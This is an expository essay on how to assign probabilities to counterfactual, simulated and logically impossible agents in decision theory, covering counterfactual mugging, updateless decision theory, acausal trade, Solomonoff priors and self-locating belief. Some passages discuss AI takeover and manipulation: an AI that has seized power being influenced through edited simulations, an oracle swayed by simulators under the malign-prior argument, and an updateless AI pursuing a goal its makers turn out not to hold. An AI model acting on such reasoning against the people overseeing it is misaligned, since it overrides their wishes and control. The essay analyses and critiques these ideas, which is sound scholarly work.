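# Probabilities for counterfactual and simulated agents in decision theory

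## What is a counterfactual agent, and why would anyone give it a probability?

A counterfactual agent is one that does not exist but would have existed if something had been different. One example is the child two strangers would have had if they had met. Another is the richer version of a gambler that would have left the casino if a coin had landed the other way. The idea matters in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

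Decision-makers can ordinarily ignore anyone who does not exist. Since 2009, though, philosophers and AI researchers, many of them writing on the online forum LessWrong, have argued over cases where ignoring such agents seems like a mistake. In these cases, somebody predicts what an agent would do in a situation that never happens and gives out rewards based on that prediction. The agent has to weigh a loss in one possible world against a gain in another, so it needs a probability for each world, including worlds it already knows are not the actual one. Larger proposals require the same weighing, including bargains that possible agents would have made before it was settled which of them would exist, and a trade between AI projects that succeed and AI projects that fail.

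### Priors, updating and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. A prior is the set of credences a person holds before taking some evidence into account. Updating replaces the prior in two steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls zeroing and rescaling. The person sets her credence to zero in every possibility the evidence rules out, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1. For example, someone in a windowless room might give 40% to rain, 30% to cloud and 30% to sunshine. If a visitor tells her the sun is not out, she sets sunshine to zero and divides the other two credences by their sum, 0.7, which gives about 57% for rain and 43% for cloud.

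A counterfactual agent exists only in possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. A person who updates on everything she knows therefore gives it probability zero, which causes trouble because her calculations then leave out whatever would have happened to it.

Those calculations are usually of expected utility. For each option, the person multiplies the value of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if she takes the option, and adds up the results. The probabilities can differ from one option to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He has forgotten that studying changes the probability of passing. Decision theorists all agree that this is a mistake, but they disagree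 about which other kinds of connection between an act and an outcome should count in the calculation.

### Counterfactual mugging

Much of the later argument goes back to a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a stock character in these puzzles, is perfectly honest and can reliably predict what people would do. It tells a woman that it has just tossed a fair coin and is asking her for $100 because the coin came up tails. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over the $100 on tails. She had never heard of the game before, will never meet Omega again, and will gain nothing by paying.

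| | Before the toss | After seeing tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = +$4,950 | 1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100 |
| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 |

The payoffs are the same in both columns. Updating changes only the probability of heads, from 0.5 to 0, and this reverses the verdict.

Paying can be the better policy even when the prior probability of heads is far below 0.5. If that probability is p, the policy of paying is worth $10,000 × p − $100 × (1 − p), which is positive whenever p exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. Omega doesn't have to be infallible either. With a fair coin, paying is better if being a payer raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

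If the woman had known about the game in advance, she could have committed to paying Omega. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if she refuses. According to LessWrong's page on the puzzle, people generally agree that anyone who can commit beforehand should do so, and disagree only about what someone who never had the chance should do.

The case for paying anyway is that the coin could just as easily have landed heads, and then her winnings would have depended on this decision. If she wants to be the sort of person who pays, she has to pay when somebody asks. The case against is that she knows how the coin landed. One commenter under Nesov's post objected that she is not in a game with even odds of winning $10,000, since the toss is over and she lost. The two sides disagree about whether knowing the result should affect her choice at all, and neither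 has a fact wrong.

Another commenter gave a more everyday version. Two lottery tickets remain at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one on your behalf, and it loses. Do you owe him $100? Most people would say yes, but I doubt this is much evidence about Omega. You will want Bob to do you favours again, and he never made his help depend on a prediction that you would pay him back.

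Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called cousin_it independently came up with a symmetric variant that makes a cleaner test. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the person would also have paid on the other result. People who pay end up $9,900 better off on either result, and people who refuse get nothing. So always disregarding what one would have done in the other case can cost money in the actual world. The variant doesn't settle Nesov's original puzzle, because there the person who pays on tails loses $100 and only her heads counterpart gains.

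Another objection is that a person might meet someone other than Omega. A commenter imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose a person expects to meet one or the other and gives No-mega probability r. The policy of paying is worth (1 − r) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth r × $10,000, so refusing is better once r exceeds about a third. One reply was that a being who rewards payers in the same roundabout way is about as likely as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel. That seems right, but the case for paying now depends on a judgement about the relative probability of beings nobody has met.

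### What four decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best causal effects. Once the coin has landed tails, the only effect of paying is to lose $100, so a CDT agent refuses.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. If she already knows the coin landed tails, the news that she paid means only that she is $100 poorer, so she refuses too.

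Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe FDT agents as acting the way they would ideally have committed themselves to act, so an FDT agent pays in Omega's game.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that looked best under its prior, even after learning which case it is in. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. Wei Dai first set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), with Nesov's puzzle as his first example. Wei Dai's agent never gives the world where it wins a probability of zero, so it adds up the results across both worlds and decides to pay.

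CDT and EDT agents want to bind themselves in advance to an act that they will later reject. Whether a CDT agent will commit depends on when it is asked. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a case in which Omega predicts the agent's choice by scanning the agent and running the copy. A CDT agent will commit to paying if asked before the scan, because the commitment then causes the copy to pay. After the scan it refuses to commit, even if nobody has yet seen the coin. An EDT agent will still commit at that point, provided it regards its own choice as good evidence of the copy's.

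A prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins separates CDT from EDT, which Omega's game does not. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; if only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because her choice cannot affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating would be strong evidence that her twin will too. An FDT agent also cooperates, because the same reasoning produces both choices.

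Defenders of CDT don't give much weight to the objection that other people end up richer. In a related puzzle, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box only if it predicts that the person will leave behind a visible $1,000. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay, treats taking both boxes as the rational choice, even though nearly everyone who does so gets only $1,000. On that view, some situations reward irrationality, and Omega's game could be one of them.

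### Four kinds of absent agent

The literature tends to conflate several kinds of agent that a decision-maker cannot meet. These kinds call for different sorts of probability, and small changes to Omega's game are enough to give an example of each.

If a woman sees a coin land tails, the woman who would have seen heads is a counterfactual agent in the ordinary sense. The two differ in an empirical fact, how the coin landed. That fact was uncertain before the toss but is not afterwards, so anyone who still gives the woman who would have seen heads a probability must be using an earlier set of beliefs.

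Suppose that Omega makes its prediction by running the woman's decision process on a computer. That run is a simulated agent. It exists, faces the same request, and may be unable to tell itself apart from the woman. Her uncertainty is then self-locating, meaning that she might know everything about how the world is laid out and still not know which of the two she is. The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) takes from David Lewis, has two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest and throws thunderbolts, and neither knows which god he is. This kind of doubt can change what a CDT or EDT agent does. Both refuse Omega if they are certain they are not the simulation, but according to LessWrong, either may pay if it is not certain.

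A third possibility is that the universe is very large and contains real agents who reason much as the woman does but are too far away for any signal to reach. The EA Forum's *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* credits Caspar Oesterheld (2017) with the idea that by doing things that are good for such agents, we learn that they do things that are good for us. No coin toss has ruled these agents out. The uncertainty is again empirical, but it concerns how many of them there are and what they want.

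A final version of the game replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega asks for $100 if the 10,000th decimal digit is even and pays out if it is odd. The digit is 8, so an agent who would have existed "had it been odd" is logically impossible, since no consistent world contains her. Before doing the calculation, a person can reasonably be 50% sure that the digit is odd. This is logical uncertainty, which is ignorance of something she could in principle work out. It is less clear whether the game still makes sense. A contributor to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that if the digit is in fact odd, there is no answer to what a person would have done after verifying that it was even, because a correct check would have shown her that it was odd.

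Writers can easily slip from one kind of agent to another in mid-argument. *Counterfactual trade* (owencb, 2015) proposes that people can trade with counterfactual versions of each other. A commenter asked how anybody could trade with a figment of his own imagination. The author answered that the partners could be real people elsewhere in a large multiverse, and the commenter replied that they were then not counterfactual. I think the commenter was right about the word, and the difference affects what we have to estimate. If the partner is real but distant, we have to estimate what the universe contains, and that estimate gives us no reason to assign any weight to a partner who exists nowhere.

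### Acausal trade

In acausal trade, two agents that cannot affect each other each do something for the other's benefit, because each can predict or model the other's policy. LessWrong's page on the idea gives an example with two agents, T, which mostly values time, and S, which mostly values space. T is in a universe with plenty of space and little time, and S is in the opposite position.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that T and S can each use their own universe for their own ends and gain 1 unit of what they value, or do the other a favour by using it for the other's ends, which gives the other 10 units. They get 1 each if neither does the favour and 10 each if both do. T cannot check that S exists, but has credence q that S exists and will do the favour exactly if T does. Doing the favour then brings T an expected 10q units instead of a certain 1, so it is worth doing when q is above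 10%. This assumes that T cares about what happens in a universe it will never see.

T might cheat by keeping its own universe while S still does T the favour. The usual answer is that a partner good enough to predict T's policy would also predict the cheating, and so would not do the favour. That answer is only as good as the prediction. The thought experiment stipulates Omega's powers, but T needs some reason to believe that S can model it.

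### What is in dispute

The most basic difficulty is that there may be no definite probability to use. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in Nesov's sum came from, and the reply that Omega tossed a fair coin doesn't settle the question. In a postscript, Nesov supposes that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the branches of a many-worlds universe. A person who knows nothing about the coin still has a credence of 50% in heads, but the share of branches containing heads is close to zero. The break-even probability was just under 1%, so the person should pay if they use their credence and refuse if they use the share of branches. In messier cases, it may be unclear even which possibility is under discussion. A commenter on owencb's essay asked what it would mean for a white slaveowner in the early nineteenth-century United States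 to swap places with a person he enslaved, when any world in which that happened would have made both of them utterly different people.

Even when the probability is fixed, people disagree about whether an agent should update on its own existence. Suppose Omega had flipped the coin to decide whether to create the woman. Her existence rules out every world in which she was never created, just as seeing tails ruled out heads. If she updates, those worlds get no weight in her choice. If she follows UDT, they keep their prior weight, and she may owe something to people who would have existed in her place.

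To make a deal, T also has to estimate whether S exists, what S wants, what S could deliver and whether S can predict T, all without observing S. This looks manageable with only two resources and two goals. But according to LessWrong's page, when goals are complex, an agent might be unable to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing and trading. The page suggests spreading favours over many possible partners in proportion to their probability.

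## Is the probability of a counterfactual agent well defined?

Spreading favours over possible partners in proportion to their probability only works if each partner has a probability. For that probability to be well defined, it needs a basis, and two agents who both know the basis should arrive at the same number. People have proposed several bases: earlier credences, physical chances, frequencies, credences about mathematics, priors based on simplicity, and degrees of caring. Which of these the woman uses hardly matters when Omega tosses an ordinary fair coin, but it matters a great deal for agents that differ from anything she has observed.

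### Conditioning on something known to be false

The usual definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose the woman has seen tails and wants to know how likely Omega would have been to pay her, given heads. Her credence in heads is now 0, and so is her credence in "heads and Omega pays". The conditional probability is the second credence divided by the first, or 0/0, which is undefined. Rescaling her credences can't help, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

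This problem does not show up in Nesov's puzzle because the puzzle stipulates what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. A real bargain has no such stipulation, so anyone who wants to trade with an agent she knows does not exist has to estimate what it would have wanted and whether it would have kept its side of the bargain. Both estimates are conditional on the agent existing.

The easiest fix is to use the credences the agent held before the toss, when heads had a probability of 0.5 and the ratio was defined. Another is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by a ratio. P(A given B) can then have a value even when P(B) is zero, but the axioms require these values only to be consistent with each other and mostly don't determine what they are.

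Game theorists meet the same difficulty when a player makes a move that nobody expected. One standard method is to assume that players make every possible mistake with some tiny probability, condition on the move, and then let the tiny probabilities shrink to zero. The answer depends on how fast they shrink relative to one another. Suppose that either mistake X or mistake Y could have led to the present position. If both mistakes have probability ε, the conditional probability of X is 1/2. If X has probability ε and Y has ε², the conditional probability of X is ε / (ε + ε²), which approaches 1. The rules of the game may give no reason to prefer either assumption.

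Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, uses people's choices to identify such beliefs. His "implausible events" have zero prior probability but can still affect what someone chooses beforehand. He proves that his theory is the smallest departure from expected utility that lets these choices reveal what the person would believe after such an event. But the agent considers an implausible event unlikely and still possible, whereas a woman who has just watched the coin land tails doesn't think heads is still possible.

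Philosophers have also proposed imaging, which moves the probability of each world to the most similar world where the supposition is true. This always gives an answer if there is always a most similar world, but often there isn't one.

### Which earlier credence?

A person's earlier credence depends on the evidence she had at the time and the prior she started from, and two people who shared both would agree on it. But she has held many earlier credences, so we have to choose which one to use. The woman in Nesov's puzzle had never heard of the game, so she never had a credence about this coin. Abram Demski (2024) points out in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that people discussing such puzzles usually construct a sensible prior from the story and then assume that the agent has it.

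Going back to too early a prior also causes problems. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gave 50% to ending up on Earth and 50% to ending up in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update. With Nesov's payoffs, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 on Earth. If the lizards' reward is worth more than that, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse to pay Omega, even though it knows it will never meet the lizards. Such worlds are hard to exclude from the prior because an agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds.

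Demski also imagines Omega coming back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. Each request is the same, so an updateless agent that gave heads 50% will pay forever. Demski suspects that many people who paid happily in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth. He considers a rule under which the agent uses its credences from an earlier time but keeps moving that time forward, so that it eventually takes every fact into account and stops paying. He doesn't fully endorse the rule, and it doesn't settle how fast the agent should catch up. Two agents that caught up at different speeds would give the heads world different weights on the same day.

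### Physical chance and branch weight

A physical chance doesn't depend on what anybody believes. In the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, it is the branch weight of an outcome, and physicists who agree about an experiment calculate the same number. They can prepare a particle so that one result has a weight of 3/4 and the other 1/4. A commenter on *PSA: There's a third option in the "measure problem"* (2026) used such a case to argue that counting worlds can't replace probabilities, because the two outcomes aren't equally likely. Some critics doubt that branch weights are probabilities, because every outcome happens on some branch.

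Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone can calculate a branch weight. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi (2026) says that when he gives a 10% chance of rain tomorrow, he has no idea how much quantum effects matter to the weather and clearly isn't talking about them. Branch weights also depend on the moment from which they are calculated. Heads may have almost no weight once a coin is in the air, but could have had close to 50% a year earlier, before tiny quantum differences had time to grow. Using branch weights therefore still requires picking a moment. They also don't help with a digit of pi, which is the same on every branch. For AI projects, the branch weight of success may be far from anyone's credence, and people dispute which of the two should set the terms of a trade.

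### Frequency in a very large universe

In a large enough universe, agents much like the counterfactual one may exist somewhere, and its probability could be defined as how common they are. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats cooperation between such agents as a bargaining problem in which each is uncertain about the others' values and circumstances. The contents of the universe determine how common these agents are, so two agents with the same evidence about the universe should reach similar estimates, provided they agree on which agents to count.

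If a universe has infinitely many inhabitants, there is no way to choose one at random with equal chances. *A system of infinite ethics* evaluates a universe by asking how someone would feel about being in it. A critic replied that if this means being a randomly chosen inhabitant, equal probabilities can't sum to 1 in an infinite population. The total would be infinite if everyone had the same positive probability, and zero if everyone had probability zero.

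Counting through the population and taking a limit doesn't give a well-defined probability either, because the limit depends on the order in which we count. Suppose infinitely many agents value time and infinitely many value space. If we list them alternately, the share that values time approaches one half. If we list two that value time for each one that values space, the share approaches two thirds, even though both lists include every agent.

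*PSA* proposes adding up everything that happens in every possible world. To do this, it uses number systems in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity, an idea it takes from a paper by Toby Ord. It acknowledges that the sums would still depend on the order of addition and suggests that the only principled order might come from the simplicity of programs. Relying on program simplicity would bring back much of what the proposal was meant to avoid.

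### How the answer depends on the description

Frequencies also need a reference class, meaning a set of cases similar enough to count together. Matolcsi isn't sure how to define which days are similar enough even when estimating the probability of rain, and he doesn't see how to define similar cases for the probability that the Russia-Ukraine war ends in 2026. Defining a reference class is even harder for counterfactual agents, since nobody has a track record of them.

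One tempting way to assign probabilities to counterfactual agents is to list the possibilities and give them equal weight. Suppose that exactly one of six AI projects would have won if history had gone differently. A company runs four of them and a government runs one, and all five would have built an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. A university runs the sixth, which would have built an AI whose goal is to prove theorems. An agent is considering a favour that would make it lose 1 unit in every case and gain 4 units if the theorem-proving AI is the one that would have won.

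| Equal weight for each | Probability of the theorem-proving AI | Expected gain from the favour |
|---|---|---|
| Project (six) | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| Builder (company, government, university) | 1/3 | +1/3 |
| Final goal (paperclips, theorems) | 1/2 | +1 |

The projects are the same in every row, but the agent should refuse if it sorts them individually and accept if it sorts them by builder or by goal. The probability in the last row also depends on how we define a goal. It falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if we count steel paperclips and plastic paperclips as different goals.

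Evidence could favour one way of sorting. If money decides who wins and the three builders have equal budgets, it makes sense to sort by builder. But in that case the budgets justify the probability, and equal weighting adds nothing. Without such evidence, two agents could both weight the possibilities equally and still disagree about whether to make a deal.

### The world in which our positions are reversed

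In an essay on counterfactual trade, Owen Cotton-Barratt (posting as owencb) tries to make it easier to find a partner by starting from counterfactuals that are easy to imagine. Agents A and B are in one scenario, and A can easily imagine another containing A′ and B′, who are very similar to A and B. If B′ can imagine the first scenario just as easily, then A can help B while B′ helps A′. The trade is worthwhile if A cares about A′ and B′ cares about B.

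He suggests that some ordinary morality could work this way. The rule of treating others as you would like to be treated is roughly what you would get by trading with the world in which your positions are reversed. People can also imagine swapping places with a neighbour more easily than with somebody from a distant society, which might explain why they feel more obligation towards those close to them. He doesn't claim that people actually came to hold these views this way.

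The example of the white slaveowner was a problem because no definite world matched the description. owencb agreed that this counterfactual was "definitely underspecified", as many are. He thought people would be less confident of having a partner there and would want a better ratio of benefit to cost. He added that the two positions don't have to mirror each other, so any world where the enslaved person had power over the slaveowner might be enough.

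This is a reasonable answer about how people might behave, but it doesn't supply the missing probability. Replacing one ill-defined world with a large class of worlds requires someone to weight the worlds in that class. How readily a scenario comes to mind may give A some evidence about whether B′ is thinking of A, but it is very weak evidence about whether B′ exists.

### Logically impossible agents

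A 50% credence that the 10,000th digit of pi is odd depends on how much of the calculation a person has done and on her view that odd and even digits are about equally common. Two people who have done the same work and share that view will agree. Once one of them finishes the calculation, her credence becomes 0 or 1. The standard axioms of probability don't allow the 50% credence, since they give every logical truth a probability of 1.

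Some people think an agent should keep acting on the 50% after it knows the answer. DiGiovanni reconstructs their reason, with low confidence, in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*. If you see yourself as an algorithm running in many possible worlds, rather than as a physical object in the real one, it might make sense to follow a policy that doesn't update on a digit of pi. Demski expects this to be harder to accept over time. He asks anyone who would keep paying Omega every week over a coin to imagine paying every week over a digit of pi.

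*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) requires much more than a credence about one digit. It describes a future in which humans run simulated worlds and edit the minds inside them so that the inhabitants accept false mathematics and never notice. The edits would change what the essay calls Kingmaker Logic, the facts that determine which kind of agent ends up in charge, such as how hard it is to build an AI that shares its makers' aims. A ruler in one of these worlds would believe that nobody could challenge it. The simulators would give it resources in the real world if it treated weaker agents kindly, and would be less generous if it treated them harshly.

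The purpose is to influence an AI that really has taken over. Such an AI could never completely rule out that its proof of its own supremacy was an edit, so the author hopes it would spare humans a tiny part of the universe, such as 0.0000001%.

The simulations involve nothing impossible, since they are just computers running edited minds. But the AI has the difficult task of assigning a probability to an outer world where things it believes it has proved are false. It then has to guess what the people there want. In a comment on the essay, Matolcsi asked which agents the AI should be nice to, and whether it should preserve every rock in case rocks counted. The author replied that the universe has room for all weaker agents and that evolution would rarely produce beings who want humans to suffer. Matolcsi answered that beings in a logically different world needn't have evolved, and that even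 a preference for short hypotheses might be unreliable there. He had no idea how to determine the distribution of such worlds.

*Karma Tests* concedes that an AI couldn't imagine some of these worlds, since any attempt to work out what would happen if 2 + 2 were 5 would use ordinary arithmetic. The paper's hope is that the AI would still give the other worlds a little probability. That isn't enough, because although a large reward can make a very unlikely test worth taking seriously, the same is true of a very unlikely test that rewards harshness. The AI needs to know which of the two is more probable, and nobody has suggested a way to find out.

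Matolcsi would rather begin with a Schelling point, an option that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. His example is the set of AIs and human groups that win the AI race on the quantum branches that have split off since the release of ChatGPT. They could trade with each other first and extend the deals to more unusual partners later. The reference class is then a convention, but one that agents might arrive at independently.

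### A prior based on simplicity

Solomonoff induction is an attempt to define the prior someone should have before observing anything. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that could have produced their observations and gives more weight to shorter programs. There are 2ⁿ programs n bits long, so if each had a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the weights would add up to 1 at every length and to infinity overall. The weights therefore have to fall a little faster, for example as 2⁻ⁿ/n². No algorithm can calculate the resulting prior exactly, but people's guesses could still be judged against it.

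The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai (2009) objects that a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, whereas a prior based on program length contains information about which machine somebody picked. Matolcsi notes that on some convoluted machine, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing next door" is a very short program.

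Defenders reply that changing the machine can only change the weights by a limited factor. If a 100-bit translator lets one machine run the other's programs, the factor is around 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and enough evidence will eventually outweigh it. A comment on Cole Wyeth's essay *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* adds that a version restricted to programs of limited length and running time is computable and still roughly independent of the machine. This defence is good for questions like whether the sun will rise, but much weaker for counterfactual agents, because nobody will ever observe one and the evidence needed to outweigh the factor may never arrive.

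The prior also excludes any world that a program couldn't produce. Matolcsi recalls an example of Wei Dai's in which trustworthy aliens say they have a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this, so the prior gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero, and no evidence could ever raise it. The probability that such aliens would act in a particular way, given that they exist, is again 0/0.

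Agents inside the hypotheses could also influence the predictions. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some short programs describe universes whose inhabitants could simulate us and alter their simulations to change what somebody using the prior expects. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the argument. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, gets a similar result without the formal prior. In his example, humans ask an honest, superintelligent oracle whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight some aliens or give in. Fighting looks better by any normal calculation, but the oracle reasons that simulations of this moment are easy to run and probably outnumber the real one. It guesses that most simulators share the aliens' values and will show it a satisfied president if it recommends giving in, so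 it predicts that giving in will go well. Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability when the decision matters far more outside a simulation than inside one. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist says Christiano's argument never made sense to him. Part of the dispute is whether agents in a program could understand the prior well enough to control it while using much less computing power than it takes to run the prior. One reply there was that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. Wyeth, previously a sceptic, now gives the argument some credence but has many reservations. If the argument works, a universal prior would be a poor neutral basis for bargaining with agents in other worlds, since some of them could have influenced it.

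### Weights as degrees of caring

Wei Dai considers four readings of the weights on possible worlds. The weights might be beliefs about which world is real, if only one is, or about which world we are in, if all of them are. They might instead measure how real each world is. He leans towards a fourth reading, in which all possible worlds are real and the weights represent how much an agent cares about each. Every reading involves some arbitrary choice, but he thinks arbitrariness is easier to tolerate in values than in beliefs.

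This reading fits how probabilities enter decisions, since an agent's choices don't separate the weight it gives a world from the value it places on what happens there. It also avoids a difficulty with defining probabilities by bets. Matolcsi likes betting odds as a definition but finds that the prize is rarely worth the same in every world. Ten dollars buys little during hyperinflation, for example. Imagining the prize as a happy planet appearing somewhere far away helps, but when he asks for the probability that we are in a simulation, he can't say whether the planet would appear inside it. Bets work even less well for a world already known not to be actual, because they can never pay out. We can only ask how much the agent would give up here for the sake of what happens there, which is close to asking how much it cares about what happens there.

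A commenter under Wei Dai's essay asked why, on this view, anyone should accept a prior that gives weight to worlds where horrible things happen to him, when he could choose to care only about worlds where everything turns out the way he wants. Wei Dai replied that people don't in fact care that way. He asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if somebody proved that all possible worlds are real. If not, he already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter agreed that this was a good point. Wei Dai's reply shows that most people's concern isn't arbitrary in practice, but it is no argument against someone who would buy the tickets.

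Agreement now depends on shared values. Suppose that T and S, the traders who value time and space, can each still give up 1 unit to provide the other with 10. Each will make the trade if it cares about the other's world more than a tenth as much as its own. If T cares a fifth as much and S a twentieth, there is no deal, even though neither has made a mistake that the other could correct.

Demski has looked at setting the weights by negotiation. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), he imagines building an AI when we think it equally likely that humans value puppies or rainbows. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if we value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if we value puppies. Suppose also that, under either set of values, what the AI would have done in the other case matters as much as what it actually does. The expected value is then 100 for always making rainbows, 90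 for always making puppies, and 95 for making whichever one people turn out to value. An updateless AI will therefore make rainbows even after learning for certain that people want puppies.

Demski proposes choosing the policy as a bargain between the two hypotheses. The policy must do at least as well under each hypothesis as an AI that updated would, and the AI looks for the one with the largest product of gains above that level. In this example, any policy that does better under one hypothesis does worse under the other, so the AI makes what people want. In general, the chosen policy is the best one under some prior, which Demski calls "fair" to distinguish it from the "honest" prior that the AI started with. A commenter objected that if both hypotheses really imply indifference between universes, then making rainbows is correct because rainbows take fewer resources.

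Fair weights can't simply replace a probability in a deal with an absent agent, because they result from a bargain and using them to work out the terms of that bargain would be circular. They also require an honest prior, and how that prior is divided into hypotheses can affect the outcome. Demski suggests reducing this effect by giving more probable hypotheses more influence. In his earlier essay, he points out that bargaining doesn't directly justify paying Omega, since the agent in the heads branch has nothing to offer the agent in the tails branch in return.

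### Could a decision do without exact probabilities?

An agent can often make a decision without a full set of probabilities. Multiplying all the weights by the same number never changes which option is best, so only their ratios matter. In Omega's game, the agent only needs to know whether the heads world deserves more than a hundredth of the weight of the tails world, not what fraction of all possible worlds either one represents. But ratios depend just as much on how the possibilities are described. The odds against the theorem-proving AI were 5 to 1 when we sorted by project and 1 to 1 when we sorted by goal. An agent also needs a ratio for every world that its policy affects, which includes Lizard World if its prior is broad.

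Another option is to use a range of probabilities. If the woman can only narrow the probability of the heads world to between 2% and 50%, she should still follow the policy of paying, because the whole range is above the break-even point of just under 1%. A range doesn't settle the favour for the theorem-proving AI, because the favour breaks even at 1/4 and the three ways of sorting gave probabilities from 1/6 to 1/2.

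Decision theorists have several rules for such cases, and they give different answers. Maximality permits any option that no alternative beats under every probability in the range, so it permits both doing the favour and refusing. Judging each option by its worst case favours refusing, because doing the favour loses 1/3 of a unit at the low end of the range. Minimising the largest possible regret recommends doing the favour, because refusing could forgo an expected gain of 1. Using a range therefore avoids an arbitrary choice of probability but requires a choice of rule. A commenter on *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* doubts that the range contains anything useful beyond what holds under every probability in it.

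Some philosophers think a rational person's credences shouldn't be ranges. Vasco Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, endorses an argument that Adam Elga published under the same title in 2010. Suppose someone's credence in a claim ranges from 10% to 90%. She is offered a bet that loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, followed by a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Taking both guarantees her $5. Yet each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in her range, so maximality allows her to turn down the first and then the second.

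One reply is that if she knows about both offers in advance, she should compare whole plans, and taking both bets beats taking neither whatever her credence is. The same would apply to an agent dealing with many absent partners. It could do worse by judging each favour separately, because favours that look optional individually may belong to a package that is better under every probability in the range.

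## How should an agent judge whether it is the simulated copy?

An agent who knew the exact probability of every possible world would still have self-locating uncertainty. If Omega predicts the woman's choice by simulating her, she still needs a credence that she is the simulation, and she can't get it by learning more about the coin or the universe.

### Indifference between duplicates

Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. He then learns from a message that the Earth's defenders have made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, where it is receiving the same message and thinking the same thoughts. They will torture the duplicate if it tries to destroy the Earth and treat it well if it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should give equal credence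 to being the duplicate and being Dr. Evil, which gives him a strong reason to surrender.

The argument relies on a principle of indifference about centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one individual and one moment marked as "me, now". Under the principle, two centred worlds deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals couldn't tell their experiences apart. The principle covers only copies within one world, so it doesn't determine how Dr. Evil should divide his credence between a world with one duplicate and a world with a thousand.

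Elga also distinguishes duplication from ordinary sceptical worries. Dr. Evil can dismiss the idea that he is a brain in a vat if he has no reason to think such brains exist. He can't dismiss the possibility that he is the duplicate on those grounds, because he knows that somebody with exactly his present thoughts is wrong about being on the moon.

Elga supports the equal split with a case in which researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of heads. On heads they wake only Al, and on tails they wake only the duplicate. Elga holds that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads 10%. Now suppose the researchers wake both men however the coin lands, and one of them learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. He is in the same position as the man who woke alone,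 so he should also give heads 10%. That answer is right only if, before learning this, he thought he was equally likely to be either man.

The weak step is the claim that the man learns nothing merely from waking. If his credence in being Al was *a*, his credence in heads after waking is 0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)). This equals the original 10% only when *a* is 1/2. Somebody who was 90% sure of being Al would raise his credence in heads to 50%. So the argument seems to assume the indifference it is meant to prove.

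Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A person who bets on a fair coin faces a measurable risk. Dr. Evil has no record of how often people in his position turn out to be duplicates, so a credence of exactly 50% may be more precise than his evidence supports, and a range might describe his position better. Weatherson adds that such principles tend to become incoherent in paradoxical cases. For example, equal credences over infinitely many duplicates can't sum to 1. He also finds problems with Elga's concept of evidence. If a person's evidence includes what he is really looking at, then Dr. Evil and his duplicate have different evidence, even though neither could tell.

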